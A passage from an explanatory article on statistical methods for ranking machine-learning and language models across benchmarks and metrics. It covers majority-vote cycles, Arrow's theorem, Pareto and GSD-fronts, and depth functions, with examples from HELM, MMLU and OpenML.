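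The intervals for separate tasks are probably more useful. On TabArena, the neural network RealMLP and the decision-tree method CatBoost have identical prediction intervals, but RealMLP's ranks are more certain on regression tasks, where the answer is a number, and CatBoost's are more certain on tasks with several categories. Neuhof and Benjamini also compared 15 language models on 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the intervals overlapped almost completely, and Neuhof and Benjamini call the models statistically interchangeable. That wording is too strong, because the test may have had too few questions to show the differences.

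### Dominance and majority cycles

When a leaderboard has several criteria, one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Dominance is a partial order, and the models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. The front can be too large to help anyone choose. For example, none of these three models dominates another on the formal logic questions in MMLU:

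| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from HELM, a project that records several metrics for each language model, to test majority voting as a way to order models that the metrics leave unordered. Each metric casts one vote on each pair of models, and the majority decides. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These majorities form a cycle, so any complete ranking has to overrule at least one of them.

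Majority voting also ignores the size of each difference. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, even though its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower, a trade few users would accept.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two existing ones. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's speed rank. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude fell to fifth, although neither model had changed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Many benchmarks rank models by mean win rate, which gives the same order as averaging ranks and so has the same problem.

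Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three models and two metrics, any method that turns every possible set of rankings into a consistent complete ranking has at least one of three flaws. It can rank a model below one that it beats on every metric, the order it gives two models can depend on how other models rank, or its ranking always follows a single metric.

### When majority voting works

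Real metrics don't produce every possible set of rankings, so Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. They tested three:

- Single-peaked: the models can stand in a line so that each metric has one favourite, and models get worse by that metric the further they are from it in either direction.
- Group-separable: any set of at least three models splits into two groups, and each metric puts one whole group above the other. Different metrics may favour different groups.
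- Distance-restricted: no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings require an odd number of metrics, so that no vote can tie.

With three models, the metrics' rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is never last, since that model can be placed in the middle of the line. On formal logic questions, each model is last on one metric, so no arrangement along a line is single-peaked. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 is never last. It beats a newer version on time and length, and it beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length, so it wins the majority vote even though each metric ranks a different model first.

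HELM covers 23 models and 57 MMLU subjects. Gordienko and colleagues paired 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 combinations. At least one of the three patterns held in every subject for 46.5% of the combinations. The patterns guarantee that majority voting gives a consistent ranking, but they are not required for one. Counting each subject separately, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of all cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

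That sounds reassuring, but it depends heavily on the metrics. Four of the six available metrics are slightly different ways of checking whether an answer is exactly right. Limiting the comparison to sets of three metrics makes their effect clear:

| Metrics | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

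Two nearly identical accuracy metrics form a majority against the efficiency metric. The ranking is consistent because efficiency hardly affects it, so the 80.84% is a better guide to what happens when criteria conflict. Even that figure comes mostly from small sets, since 60 of the 83 had only three to five models. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched over different trios of models and metrics.

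A consistent majority ranking can still change when the questions are resampled. For one set of metrics (accuracy, time and length), Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions wherever the majority ranking was consistent. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

### Describing many partial orders at once

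Evaluators can also keep a separate partial order for each test and study how the orders vary. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) does this with a depth function, which measures how typical each order is. An order's depth is, roughly, the share of small sets of observed orders for which it lies between the orders in the set, leaving out sets that add no information. An order lies between the orders in a set if it includes every relation they all share and no relation that none of them has. For example, suppose that A beats B in one order, A beats C in another, and neither order has any other relation. An order in which A beats both B and C lies between them, but one in which B beats C does not.

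Rodemann and Blocher compared three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training, on eight training problems. They judged each optimizer by how well the network performed after a fixed time and how long it took to reach a fixed level of performance. The most typical order of the optimizers had a depth of 0.65. The least typical, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older type of network on *War and Peace*, where the plainest optimizer beat two improved versions. An average over the eight problems would have hidden this exception. Whether to keep that problem in the benchmark depends on whether users still train such networks, which depth doesn't measure.

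Depth functions have also shown that a ranking was less certain than it looked. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2024) compared 354 combinations of a language model and a method of choosing its next word. For each of 1,314 prompts, it scored the texts on coherence, diversity and predictability, and ranked one combination above another only if it scored no worse on any metric. Fitting Davidson's rating model to these comparisons gave a complete ranking, but the depth analysis found the top five incomparable. The rating model had counted incomparable pairs as ties, and therefore as evidence that the two combinations were about equally good.

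### Fronts based on stochastic dominance

The Pareto front can be smaller if evaluators look at how often each model gets good results, and not at which dataset they come from. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, give an example with accuracy and training speed on four datasets. These are the two classifiers on its Pareto front:

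| Dataset | Classifier C2 | Classifier C3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 is better on datasets 3 and 4, and C3 is better on datasets 1 and 2, so neither dominates the other. But if all four datasets are equally likely, the order of the results doesn't matter, and C3 is the better choice. In reverse order, C2's results are 0.96, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.75, and its speeds match C3's. C3's results are the same except that the first is 0.99.

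Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) extends this idea by comparing classifiers under every way of combining the criteria into one overall value that respects their order and, where meaningful, the size of differences. C3 dominates C2 if its average value is at least as high under every such combination. The GSD-front contains every classifier that no other strictly dominates. Nobody has to choose weights, and the front is never larger than the Pareto front.

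Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. They sorted the times into ordered categories because exact times depend on the computer. The Pareto front contained all seven classifiers, while the GSD-front contained only random forests, single decision trees and nearest neighbours.

The smaller front can leave out the best model for a particular user. In the four-dataset example, a user whose data resemble dataset 4 should choose C2, whose accuracy there is 0.96 against 0.75 for C3, but C2 isn't on the GSD-front. The method is therefore best for someone who doesn't yet know which kind of data they will have.

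A place on the front is also a modest achievement. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) compared human writing with five ways of generating text from Qwen 2.5 7B, using one automatic score and ratings from two of the paper's authors, who didn't know the source of each text. Human writing had the highest average on all three measures, and a statistical test put it on the front, but that placement means only that none of the five methods dominated it. The test result held only if at most one of the 50 prompts was unrepresentative, and Qwen 2.5 7B is far weaker than current models, so the study is little evidence about how human writing compares with AI writing today.

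### Choosing one model

The obvious objection to all these methods is that users need to pick one model. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* acknowledges that someone building a customer support chatbot may want a complete ranking. Jansen and colleagues accept that the GSD-front often contains several classifiers, and say its main purpose is to check whether a new classifier could improve on those already in use.

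If two models are unordered only because of noise, the objection is easy to answer. The user can pick the model with the higher rating, since the ratings are still the best estimate of which is better, or the cheaper one if the intervals overlap. Publishing raw ranks alongside intervals, as Arena does, supports both choices.

If the criteria conflict, there is no best estimate without priorities, and a complete ranking hides the priorities of whoever made it. Gordienko and colleagues suggest a procedure that uses the user's priorities only when necessary. If the majority votes form a consistent ranking, the user adopts it. If not, the user looks for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, the user takes the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and chooses from that shortlist by whatever matters most for the application.

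The procedure was tested on 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine learning results. It named a single winner for 61 of them, because 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. For 18 of the other 19, it produced a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

This procedure is a good answer to the claim that partial orders give users no guidance, but it relies on majority votes. Adding a second speed metric would therefore give speed a second vote, and a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Alternatively, users can rule out models that miss their minimum requirements and then apply dominance to the rest. In the formal logic example, the majority procedure shortlists all three models, but only GPT-4 meets a minimum accuracy of 0.60.
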